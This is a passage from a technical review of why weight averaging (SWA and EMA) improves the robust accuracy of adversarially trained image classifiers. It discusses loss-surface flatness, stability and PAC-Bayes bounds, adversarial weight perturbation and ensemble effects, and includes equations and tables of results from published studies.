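whose minimum is at zero and whose curvature is $1 - a\sin w$, so that it is flatter just to the right of the minimum than just to the left. With a constant learning rate, the long-run mean of the weights is always greater than zero. A step that lands on the steep side meets a strong gradient back towards the minimum, while a step to the gentle side meets a weak one, so the weights spend more time on the gentle side. Averaging cancels the fluctuation around this mean but not the displacement. Hu and colleagues present the displacement as a limitation, since the training loss there is slightly above its minimum. The same displacement also puts the average on flatter ground, although the effect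 is small. With $a = 0.5$ and a variance of 0.1 in the weights, the mean moves by about 0.024 and the curvature falls by about 1%.

Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD stopped at the edge of a basin, where the loss was similarly asymmetric. The training loss rose steeply on one side and slowly on the other, and the SWA weights lay further towards the gentle side. Morales-Brotons and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by He and colleagues, who proposed that averaging generalises better because of such asymmetric valleys.

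The benefit comes from the difference between training and test data. If the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly, the loss can rise a lot for weights on a steep slope. In the $e^w$ example, let the test loss be shifted by 0.5 to the left or right with equal probability. The expected loss then rises in proportion to the curvature, by 0.35 at $w = 1$, 0.13 at the midpoint and 0.05 at $w = -1$. The midpoint's expected test loss is 0.13, still much lower than the 1.07 at $w = 1$ and 0.41 at $w = -1$. Most of that advantage comes from its lower training loss, and flatness contributes less.

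None of these examples shows that averaging flattens the loss of an adversarially trained network. Whether it does depends on the shape of the loss between the weights being averaged, which has to be measured. PAC-Bayes bounds are one way to relate the measured flatness to test error.

### How the attack changes the loss surface

The adversarial loss is the inner maximum of the training objective, taken over perturbations of the input. The perturbation that attains this maximum changes with the weights, so the worst-case attack on an averaged network differs from the attack on any of its checkpoints.

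If the ordinary loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier, this works in favour of averaging. Let $\bar\delta$ be the worst perturbation for the average of $m$ sets of weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$. Then

$$L\big(f_{\bar\theta}(x+\bar\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+\bar\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+\delta),y\big).$$

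The left-hand inequality follows from convexity, as it would without an attacker. The right-hand inequality holds because a perturbation that is worst for the average need not be worst for each member. This extra gain grows as the members differ more in their weaknesses, which is also the basis for viewing an averaged network as an ensemble.

In a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, averaging checkpoints removes the part of the attacker's advantage that comes from small weights whose sign is mostly noise. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, which falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight that alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 adds $0.01\varepsilon$ to this drop at each checkpoint, but its average is zero and adds nothing.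 Averaging does not help when a weight alternates between 0.09 and 0.11, because the averaged weight adds $0.1\varepsilon$, which is also the mean of what the two values add.

A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the argument can fail completely. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones generally produces a worse network. The inequality is a guide only when the checkpoints are close enough together that the loss between them is roughly convex, which is often true of checkpoints from late in one training run.

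The moving attack also affects smoothness. A loss is smooth, in the technical sense, if a small change in the weights can change its gradient only slightly. Suppose that the ordinary loss is smooth, that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit change in the weights, and that it changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the input. Two sets of weights can have different worst perturbations up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the gradients of the adversarial loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ satisfy

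$$\|\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)-\nabla L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2K\varepsilon.$$

The last term does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other, so the gradient could jump. Liu and colleagues published this bound in 2020 and concluded that the adversarial loss is not smooth. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, pointed out that the bound allows a jump but does not prove that one happens. Whether one happens depends on how the worst perturbation moves as the weights change.

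For a linear classifier, the smoothness of the adversarial loss can be worked out exactly, and it depends on the threat model. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the worst perturbation for each pixel depends only on the sign of its weight. If the weight goes from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation flips from one limit to the other, a jump of 16/255 when the limit is 8/255. Under an $\ell_2$ bound, the worst perturbation points along the weight vector and turns smoothly with it, so the adversarial loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero.

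Kanai and colleagues extended the analysis to general models, assuming that the attacker finds the optimal perturbation. The adversarial loss is locally smooth if that perturbation lies strictly inside the allowed set, and under an $\ell_2$ bound it can be smooth even when the perturbation lies on the boundary. An $\ell_\infty$ bound, which most results in this field use, gives no such assurance. Their analysis also implies that flattening the loss with respect to the input can make its gradient change faster with respect to the weights.

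A jump in the gradient appears as a kink in the loss. The simplest example is $|w|$, whose slope is 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The gradient does not shrink as SGD nears the minimum, so with a constant learning rate the weight keeps jumping across it even without gradient noise. Averaging a point at 0.5 with one at −0.5 gives the minimum and reduces the loss to zero. The loss is no flatter there, however, because moving the weight by 0.1 in a random direction raises the expected loss by 0.1 at the minimum but leaves it unchanged at $w = 0.5$. Kinks therefore give averaging more error to remove but weaken the link between averaging and flatness.

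Plain SWA and EMA leave the training loss unchanged, but some methods smooth it. Kanai and colleagues applied EntropySGD, an optimiser that repeatedly samples weights near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and moves towards their average. They proved that EntropySGD's objective is smooth even if the original loss is not, and found that using it sped up adversarial training and improved robust accuracy.

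### Stability bounds for adversarial training

The arguments so far are about the shape of the loss. A separate line of theory deals with how much the final network depends on any single training example. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on every possible input by at most a small amount $s$. The expected gap between test and training loss is then also at most $s$.

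Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, used this idea to explain robust overfitting. Imagine two training runs that start from the same weights and make the same random choices, on two datasets of $n$ images that differ in one image. Their proof for convex losses tracks the distance between the weights of the two runs:

1. With probability $1/n$, a step uses the image that differs. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the distance grows by at most $2G\eta$.
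2. Otherwise both runs use the same image. In ordinary training with a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, this step cannot push the runs further apart.
3. In adversarial training the two runs have slightly different weights and may attack the same image differently. The distance can therefore grow by up to $2K\varepsilon\eta$ at every step, however many images the dataset contains.

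Adding up the growth over $T$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$, and multiplying by $G$ to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

$$\text{generalisation gap} \;\le\; 2G\left(K\varepsilon + \frac{G}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With no attack, $\varepsilon$ is zero and enough data makes the bound as small as desired. An attack adds the term $K\varepsilon$, which remains even with infinite data and grows with every training step. Meanwhile, the training loss falls, so the sum of the two errors first declines and then rises, as in robust overfitting. The bound also gives a best time to stop training, which is earlier for larger perturbations.

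Xiao and colleagues constructed a convex loss on which the distance between the two runs grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, while their upper bound grows as $\varepsilon T$. They also trained ResNet-18 networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 against perturbations from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster for larger perturbations, and the decline was closer to linear in $T$ for small perturbations and closer to $\sqrt{T}$ for large ones. These results agree with the theory in direction, but a worst-case example and an upper bound do not show how fast a real network must overfit.

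### What the stability theorems prove about averages

Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses, averaging all the weights from a training run halves the generalisation bound compared with the final weights and leaves the bound on training error unchanged. The generalisation bound halves because, at a constant learning rate, the distance between the two runs can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so its average over the whole run is half its final value.

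Stopping training halfway would give the same generalisation bound as averaging but double the main term in the bound on training error, so averaging has an advantage over early stopping in this theory. If each method uses its own best stopping time, the main part of the combined bound is about 29% lower with averaging. This compares two upper bounds, so it suggests that an average could beat the best checkpoint but does not prove that it does.

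The advantage shrinks for averaging as people use it, and nearly disappears with a short EMA. The theorem covers an average over the entire run, including the poor early weights that SWA and EMA leave out. By the same argument, an equal-weight average over the second half of training lowers the bound by 25% at a constant learning rate. For an EMA with a decay rate of 0.995 per step, the averaged weights have a mean age of only 199 steps, so the bound falls by 0.25% in a CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 (about 78,200 steps).

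The learning-rate schedule reduces the effect further. The theorem allows varying learning rates, but averaging halves the bound only when the rate is constant. With the stepped schedule that Rice and colleagues used, averaging the whole run reduces the bound by 27%, and averaging only the last 100 epochs reduces it by about 1.5%. Gowal and colleagues gained more than a point of robust accuracy from an EMA with a short memory, so some other mechanism must explain most of that gain.

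The same calculation also shows a problem with using the bound to explain robust overfitting. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, and under this schedule 95% of that sum accumulates before the first cut at epoch 100. In practice, robust test accuracy starts to fall soon after the cut, when the bound has almost stopped growing. The bound can still hold, but it cannot explain why the cut sets off the decline.

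A later method builds averaging into training and has a stronger guarantee. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, keep an average $u$ beside the training weights $w$ and train $w$ on

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w) + \frac{p}{2}\|w-u\|^2.$$

After some steps on $w$, the method updates the average with $u \leftarrow \tau u + (1-\tau)w$, which is an EMA. The penalty pulls the training weights towards the average. If $p$ is large enough, the penalised problem has a single minimum, and replacing one of the $n$ training images moves that minimum by at most $2G/(np)$, even if the adversarial loss has kinks. The disagreement between attacks then cannot build up from step to step, and the bound no longer contains a term in $\varepsilon$ that remains with unlimited data. The method also reduced robust overfitting in the paper's experiments.

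They write that SWA "plays a similar role", but their theorem does not cover it. In SWA and in an ordinary EMA, nothing pulls the training weights back towards the average, so two runs can still drift apart, and their averages with them. The method of Hwang and colleagues is closer because it restarts training from the average after every epoch, but it has no penalty to keep the weights near the average during the epoch. The proof also requires each round of training to get very close to the minimum of the penalised problem, within a distance that shrinks as the dataset grows. A few gradient steps on a deep network are not guaranteed to get that close.

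Deep networks break several other assumptions behind these theorems. The loss is not convex in the weights, so a gradient step on the same image can push two runs apart even without an attack. The 2022 analysis includes a bound for non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to fall at least as fast as $1/t$ from the first steps, whereas common schedules hold it constant for thousands of steps. The theorem on averaging has no non-convex version. ReLU activations, which set negative signals to zero, put kinks in the ordinary loss even without an attack. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in its batch, while the proofs treat each image separately. The constants $G$ and $K$ must also hold for every set of weights and every input, so for a large network they may be too big for the bound to help predict the network's accuracy.

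## Flatness and robust accuracy: bounds and measurements

Researchers often attribute the gain in robust accuracy from averaging to weights that lie in flatter regions of the loss, where robustness is thought to carry over better from training images to test images. Theory gives this explanation some support, but the most detailed measurements do not clearly show that averaged weights lie in flatter regions.

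Flatness here refers to the weights, but flatness with respect to the input is a more direct defence. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) measures input flatness by adding up the absolute values of the loss gradient over all pixels and taking the largest such sum within the attacker's reach. Multiplying that sum by the limit on each pixel's change bounds how much an attacker can raise the loss. Flatness with respect to the weights gives no such bound, because the attacker changes only the image.

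### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network with random noise in its weights. Take trained weights $\theta$ and add Gaussian noise to each one, which gives a distribution $Q$ of slightly different networks. Before training, fix a second distribution $P$, the prior, which cannot depend on the training data. Write $R$ for the adversarial loss on the whole data distribution and $\hat R$ for the adversarial loss on the training set. The bound that Wang and colleagues use holds with high probability over the draw of the training set:

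$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[R] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\hat R] + \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P) + C.$$

The test loss under weight noise is at most the training loss under the same noise plus a complexity penalty. The penalty grows as training moves the weights away from the prior. The constant $\beta$ is usually proportional to the number of training images, so more data makes the penalty smaller. The term $C$ does not depend on $Q$.

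Flatness enters through the noise. Small random changes go uphill as often as downhill, so the slope of the loss cancels on average and the curvature remains. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight, the training loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same variance as the noise. The right-hand side then becomes, apart from $C$ and higher-order terms,

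$$\hat R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H) + \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

Weight averaging can lower this bound by reducing the training loss or the curvature. It also lowers the third term, because the average of the checkpoints always has a smaller squared norm than the checkpoints have on average, provided they differ. So even if the bound explained the whole gain from averaging, flatness would be only part of the reason.

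### Penalising curvature

Wang and colleagues use this expression as a training objective. Computing the trace for a large network costs too much, so they penalise only the part that belongs to the final layer. For one adversarial image, with features $h$ entering that layer and class probabilities $p_j$ leaving it, this part has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H_{\text{final}}) = \|h\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

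On a toy problem with a three-layer network, penalising the final layer eventually lowered the trace of the whole network almost as much as penalising every layer did.

They then compared the penalty with three other methods on vision transformers, including an EMA, which they call SWA, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change in a harmful direction. The table gives robust accuracy for plain adversarial training under the gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The hybrid network puts convolutional layers in front of the transformer.

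| Dataset and network | No addition | EMA | AWP | Curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large | 60.8% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, large hybrid | 61.7% | 57.2% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 31.7% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, large hybrid | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, base | 39.0% | 40.0% | 39.5% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, large | 44.1% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% |

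The standard error on CIFAR is up to 0.5 points, so most of the differences there are too small to be meaningful, apart from the EMA's drop of 4.5 points on the hybrid network. On ImageNet, where the standard error is about 0.2, the penalty is clearly ahead. It was also ahead there with TRADES. The large network reached 48.9% with the penalty, compared with 44.5% with the EMA, 43.2% with AWP and 40.9% with no addition.

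Flatness in general is hard to credit for the ImageNet result, because AWP is also designed to find flat weights and gained little or nothing there with plain adversarial training. The penalty can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the network, since it shrinks when the feature vectors get shorter or the predictions become more confident. With two classes, the sum in the formula is 0.5 for a 50–50 prediction and about 0.02 for a 99–1 prediction.

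The penalty also slowed training less than the EMA and AWP did. On two graphics chips, plain training processed 5.5 images per second per chip, the penalty 5.2, the EMA 4.4 and AWP 3.7. The EMA's 20% slowdown is surprisingly large for a weighted sum, but the test used a large network with batches of only 32 images, so training updated the average unusually often per image.

### Measuring flatness under attack

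A more direct approach is to train many networks, perturb their weights and see how much the adversarial loss rises. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, did this with two measures. Write $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w)$ for the adversarial loss on test images at weights $w$. The average-case measure is the mean rise under random noise $\nu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w+\nu)\big] - L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w).$$

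The worst-case measure replaces the mean with the maximum over $\nu$, which they approximate by attacking the weights and the images together. For both measures, a lower value means a flatter loss. They compute new adversarial examples for every perturbed network, since examples aimed at the original weights would understate the loss.

The size of the noise depends on the size of the weights. In each layer $l$, the noise can be at most a fraction $\xi$ of the length of that layer's weights:

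$$\|\nu^{(l)}\| \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|.$$

They set $\xi$ to 0.5 for random noise and averaged ten draws. For worst-case noise they set it to 0.00075 and kept the worst of ten attempts. A targeted change of less than a thousandth of the weights' length can therefore do more damage than a random change of half their length.

The baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs against perturbations of up to 8/255. The measurements also covered networks trained with other methods, including TRADES, AWP, weight averaging and additional unlabelled images, networks that differed in regularisation, data augmentation, learning-rate schedule, batch size or activation function, and networks that other groups had published on RobustBench.

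Across their networks, the adversarial test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case measure and 0.54 with the worst-case measure. Both measures began to worsen when robust overfitting set in and the test loss began to rise, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. An early-stopped network was therefore flatter than the same network at the end of training.

Weight averaging fits this pattern poorly. The next table compares its results with some of the others, with error rates converted to accuracies. The flatness measures and the accuracies in the first two columns are for the final weights.

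| Method | Robust test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy, early stopping | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.2% | 89.3% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 90.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| SiLU activation | 40.0% | 94.4% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 92.0% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 84.2% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
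| AWP | 45.7% | 56.9% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Unlabelled images | 51.1% | 56.8% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Averaging raised final robust accuracy by 2.8 points, but the averaged network was no flatter than the baseline on the average-case measure, which tracks robustness best. On the worst-case measure it was about 8% flatter. The comparison covers only one averaged network, and with 1,000 test images each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The final weights had also overfitted badly, and an average taken nearer peak robust accuracy might give a different result. Still, if flatness were the main reason for the gain, the averaged network should have been flatter on the average-case measure.

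The correlation also does not hold at every level of robustness. In the full set of results, the nine least robust methods have average-case values from 0.65 to 1.71, with no sign that the flatter ones are more accurate under attack. The network with SiLU, a smooth activation function, matches the averaged network in robust accuracy but is much less flat.

### Correlation, confidence and cause

Part of the correlation may come from confidence. Halving the weights and biases of a network's final layer halves all the logits, so every decision stays the same. But the loss on confidently misclassified images falls, and so does the rise in loss when noise disturbs the weights. Judged by its loss, the network now looks more robust and flatter, though its robust accuracy is unchanged. Stutz and colleagues correlate flatness mainly with the loss, and they find that when the adversarial loss is high,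 lowering it mostly reduces confidence in wrong answers. For example, label smoothing, which trains the network towards less certain predictions, nearly halved the average-case measure but added only 1.6 points of final robust accuracy.

However, greater confidence flattens the loss on training images that a network already classifies correctly. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that small networks can fit their training data perfectly at arbitrarily flat solutions, so flatness alone does not guarantee good performance on new data, though flatness combined with low-confidence predictions can. The result covers ordinary training on one-dimensional inputs, but it suggests that flatness and confidence should be measured together.

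Methods that deliberately flatten the loss offer better evidence that flatness improves robustness than a correlation does. Stutz and colleagues found that limiting the size of the weights and training with EntropySGD both made networks flatter and more robust. But these methods also stop the network from fitting its training set closely, which could reduce robust overfitting whether or not the loss becomes flatter. Robust training accuracy was 56.9% with AWP, compared with 89.3% for the baseline, while the averaged network fitted the training data as closely as the baseline did. Averaging therefore probably does not work in quite the same way as AWP.

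### Adversarial weight perturbation

Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced AWP in 2020. In *Revisiting Loss Landscape for Adversarial Robustness* they reported that adversarially trained networks with a flatter loss had a smaller gap between training and test robustness. They had also found, as Kanai and colleagues note, that adversarial training can itself sharpen the loss. AWP therefore adds a second attacker, who targets the weights:

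$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\xi\|\le\delta}\;\hat R(\theta+\xi).$$

For each batch, AWP first computes adversarial images, then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on those images. It computes the gradient there and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Finding this direction takes at least one extra gradient computation per batch, which makes AWP slower than averaging.

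Plots of the loss give a confusing picture of flatness. Stutz and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss in weight space along random directions and along directions chosen to increase it. AWP looked flatter than the baseline along the random directions but very sharp along the others, even though its measured worst-case sharpness was less than half the baseline's. Networks trained with Adam or with very small batches were more robust than the baseline but didn't look flatter.

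Gowal and colleagues conjectured that the benefits of AWP and weight averaging overlap. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) partly tested this in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*. They trained two networks on three datasets, including TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They averaged weights using an EMA with a decay rate of 0.995 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the best checkpoint.

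| Dataset | Network | No averaging | EMA | EMA and AWP | Added by AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.72% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 55.01% | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 27.36% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 30.73% | 0.51 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.58% | 0.28 |
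| TinyImageNet | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 23.22% | 0.45 |

AWP improved on averaging in all six cases, so it provides some benefit that averaging does not. If AWP added nothing, the chance of six gains out of six would be 1 in 64. But the gains are small, and the smallest are no larger than typical differences between runs.

The comparison has no networks trained with AWP alone, so a partial overlap remains possible. In the same paper, Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues did run the equivalent test for their own method, ADR, which trains the network on softened labels derived from the EMA's predictions. They tested ADR and averaging separately and together. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging alone added 1.12 points and ADR alone added 1.57, but together they added 2.04, less than the 2.69 expected if their gains simply added up. The combination fell short of the sum in all six cases,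 by between 0.47 and 1.00 points. ADR and averaging therefore overlap, which is unsurprising because both rely on the same averaged weights.

The closest figure for AWP alone comes from Stutz and colleagues, who found that it added 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 with an early-stopped ResNet-18. This is close to the 0.79 points it added on top of averaging, which would suggest that the gains from the two methods overlap little. However, the training set-ups differ, and the test on 1,000 images is too small to resolve a difference of 0.2 points.

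The ADR paper also includes a landscape plot in weight space, where the curve is flatter for ADR than for plain adversarial training. A plot in input space shows a similar result. Both plots compare ADR as a whole with the baseline, so neither isolates the effect of averaging.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, but the curvature falls by a factor of 100 in the first layer and rises by the same factor in the next. Flatness therefore cannot, by itself, explain why a network's predictions are good.

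Stutz and colleagues confirmed that this problem affects raw curvature. Rescaling their baseline by factors of 2 and 0.5 left its robust accuracy unchanged, but changed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the sharpest direction, from 1,990 to 505 and 7,936 respectively. Their own measures avoid the problem because they define noise relative to each layer's weights, so the noise scales with them. The objection still applies to the penalty of Wang and colleagues. Halving the features and doubling the final layer's weights cuts that penalty to a quarter without changing the predictions, although the objective limits this by also penalising large weights.

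Another remedy is relative flatness, which multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights, so that rescaling the layer doesn't change the measure. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) adapt it to convolutional layers in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, but study generalisation without attacks.

Correcting for the scale of whole layers does not remove every ambiguity. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class shifts all the logits equally. The probabilities do not change, but the weights and a widely used approximation to relative flatness can become arbitrarily large. The same shift would inflate the measures of Stutz and colleagues, since larger final-layer weights allow more noise. The effect is probably small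 in practice. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss sum to zero over the classes, so training never adds such a shift, and weight decay shrinks any present at the start. Rescaling single units inside a layer can also change a layer-wise measure.

### Does flatness make a network robust?

The PAC-Bayes argument starts from an adversarial loss, so it concerns how well robustness carries over to new images. A stronger claim, sometimes made, is that a network whose clean loss is flat in weight space will also resist attacks. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that this is true only close to each image.

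Their argument starts from the final layer. Changing an image changes the features $h$ that reach this layer. Because the layer is linear, a change in the features has the same effect as a suitable change in its weights $W$:

$$W(h+\Delta A h) = (W+\Delta WA)h.$$

Here $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta$ is the relative size of the change. If the loss is flat in $W$, it should therefore also change slowly with the features, and with the image too as long as the earlier layers do not amplify small changes too much.

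The guarantee holds only near the image. Walter and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks often move an image out of a sharp region and into a large flat one where the network is confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". This region can be flat because the formula for the final layer's curvature contains the predicted probabilities but not the correct label. A 99% confident mistake is therefore as flat as a 99% confident correct answer if their feature vectors have the same length.

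Opazo disputes even the local guarantee. He argues that the proof drops the slope of the loss at each image on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. At a minimum, the average slope over the training set is zero, but the slopes for individual images can still be large and cancel out. His counterexample has three identical inputs, two with one label and one with the other. The best network gives the majority label a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a majority example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the increase that the published expression allows. In five networks trained on CIFAR-10, small changes to the features along the steepest direction raised the loss by more than the curvature term for every image tested.

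Opazo's replacement bound keeps the slope term, which makes the bound valid but means that flatness alone no longer guarantees anything about a particular image. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already noted the related difficulty that averaging over the dataset can hide a large rise in the loss on one image.

Yoo and Yoon (2025) take a more favourable view in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They prove that, for every small change to an image, some change to the weights has the same effect on the output, and they bound the size of that weight change. A low loss throughout a large enough region of weight space therefore implies a low loss under attack. But the size of the required region depends on how sensitive the network is to its inputs and its weights, and it can be much larger than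 the region in which researchers measure flatness. Each image may also need a different change to the weights, whereas measures of flatness usually apply one change to many images at once.

Adversarial training may make confident mistakes less of a problem. Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the adversarially trained one was usually uncertain when it was wrong, while the ordinary one was often confident. The final layer's loss is more curved at an uncertain mistake than at a confident one, so flatness might separate right answers from wrong ones better in robust networks than in ordinary ones.

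## The averaged network as an ensemble of checkpoints

Averaging may also raise robust accuracy through an ensemble effect, which does not depend on flatness. An ensemble improves on its members when they make different mistakes. If the averaged network's output is close to the mean output of its checkpoints, the network works as an ensemble but takes no more compute to run than a single network.

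### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Take checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ whose shares of the average, $a_i$, add up to one. Write $\bar\theta$ for the average, $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \bar\theta$ for each checkpoint's distance from it, and $f_\theta(x)$ for one output of the network on a fixed image. If the output changes smoothly with the weights, then

$$f_{\theta_i}(x) \approx f_{\bar\theta}(x) + \nabla f_{\bar\theta}(x)^\top \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i^\top H_f\, \Delta_i,$$

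where $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The distances $\Delta_i$ average to zero, so the linear term cancels when we average over the checkpoints:

$$\sum_i a_i f_{\theta_i}(x) - f_{\bar\theta}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\,\Delta_i^\top H_f\,\Delta_i.$$

A single checkpoint's output differs from the averaged network's by an amount roughly proportional to the distance between their weights. The mean of the checkpoints' outputs differs by an amount proportional to the square of that distance, which is much smaller when the checkpoints are close together.

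Averaging the weights of checkpoints can closely approximate averaging their outputs when the checkpoints are close together. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, then for an input of 1, checkpoints at (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) give outputs of 1.21 and 0.81, with a mean of 1.01. The averaged weights give 1, which is about 0.2 from either checkpoint's output but only 0.01 from the mean. If the checkpoints are ten times as far apart, at (2, 2) and (0, 0), the mean output is 2 but the averaged weights still give 1, so the error grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

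Izmailov and colleagues checked the approximation in ordinary training by comparing an averaged network with an ensemble of the same kind of checkpoints. The predicted class probabilities differed by 0.079 on average, and the two gave the same label to 95.26% of images.

Rebuffi and colleagues justify the approximation for adversarial training by saying that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. That claim is usually about linearity in the input, but the approximation requires linearity in the weights. The two-weight network above is exactly linear in its input but not in its weights.

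The approximation is most likely to fail just after the learning rate is cut, when the average combines weights from before and after the cut. The new checkpoints are more robust than the old ones, so a true ensemble should have improved as they joined it. Accuracy instead drops briefly at this point, and the expansion supports Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation of the drop.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, use the same expansion to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that the gap is of second order only if the ensemble weights the checkpoints as the EMA does, and they infer that an EMA stays usefully far from an average of predictions. But the condition only identifies which ensemble the EMA approximates, namely one that gives more weight to recent checkpoints.

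### Checkpoints that fail on different images

An ensemble needs members that are about equally good but fail on different inputs. Rebuffi and colleagues looked for such members in a single training run of a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. The run used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and prevented robust overfitting in their tests. They took three snapshots with roughly the same robust accuracy and recorded which of the 10,000 test images each one misclassified under attack. On average, each snapshot made 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

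A majority vote would correct all 888 of those errors. If two of the three snapshots classify an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, no perturbation can overturn their majority, even one designed against all three. But a vote would also misclassify the images that only one snapshot classifies correctly. This argument therefore guarantees at most 888 fewer errors, and the net gain could be much smaller.

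Rebuffi and colleagues also tested real ensembles. They trained the same network twice from scratch, stopped both runs early and averaged the two networks' predictions. With standard random cropping, the pair reached a robust accuracy of 55.69% under strong attacks. They compare this with 54.44% for a single network, but elsewhere in the paper they report that figure for a network with weight averaging and 53.66% for one without. With CutMix, the pair reached 56.35%, 3.82 points above a single network.

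Averaging the weights of one CutMix run reached 57.50%, which was better than the pair, with half the training. This is plausible if the averaged network acts as an ensemble, because an EMA combines many more than two sets of weights. With standard cropping, the weight average did worse than the pair, probably because many of the late checkpoints in it had overfitted.

The best decay rates fit this explanation. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as the average covered a longer period. With standard cropping, it peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925 and then fell. Rebuffi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the benefit of more varied members and the harm from worse ones.

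### Which network should the attack target?

Hwang and colleagues use the term "dilemma of decoupling" for the choice between attacking single members of an ensemble and attacking the whole ensemble, each of which has a drawback.

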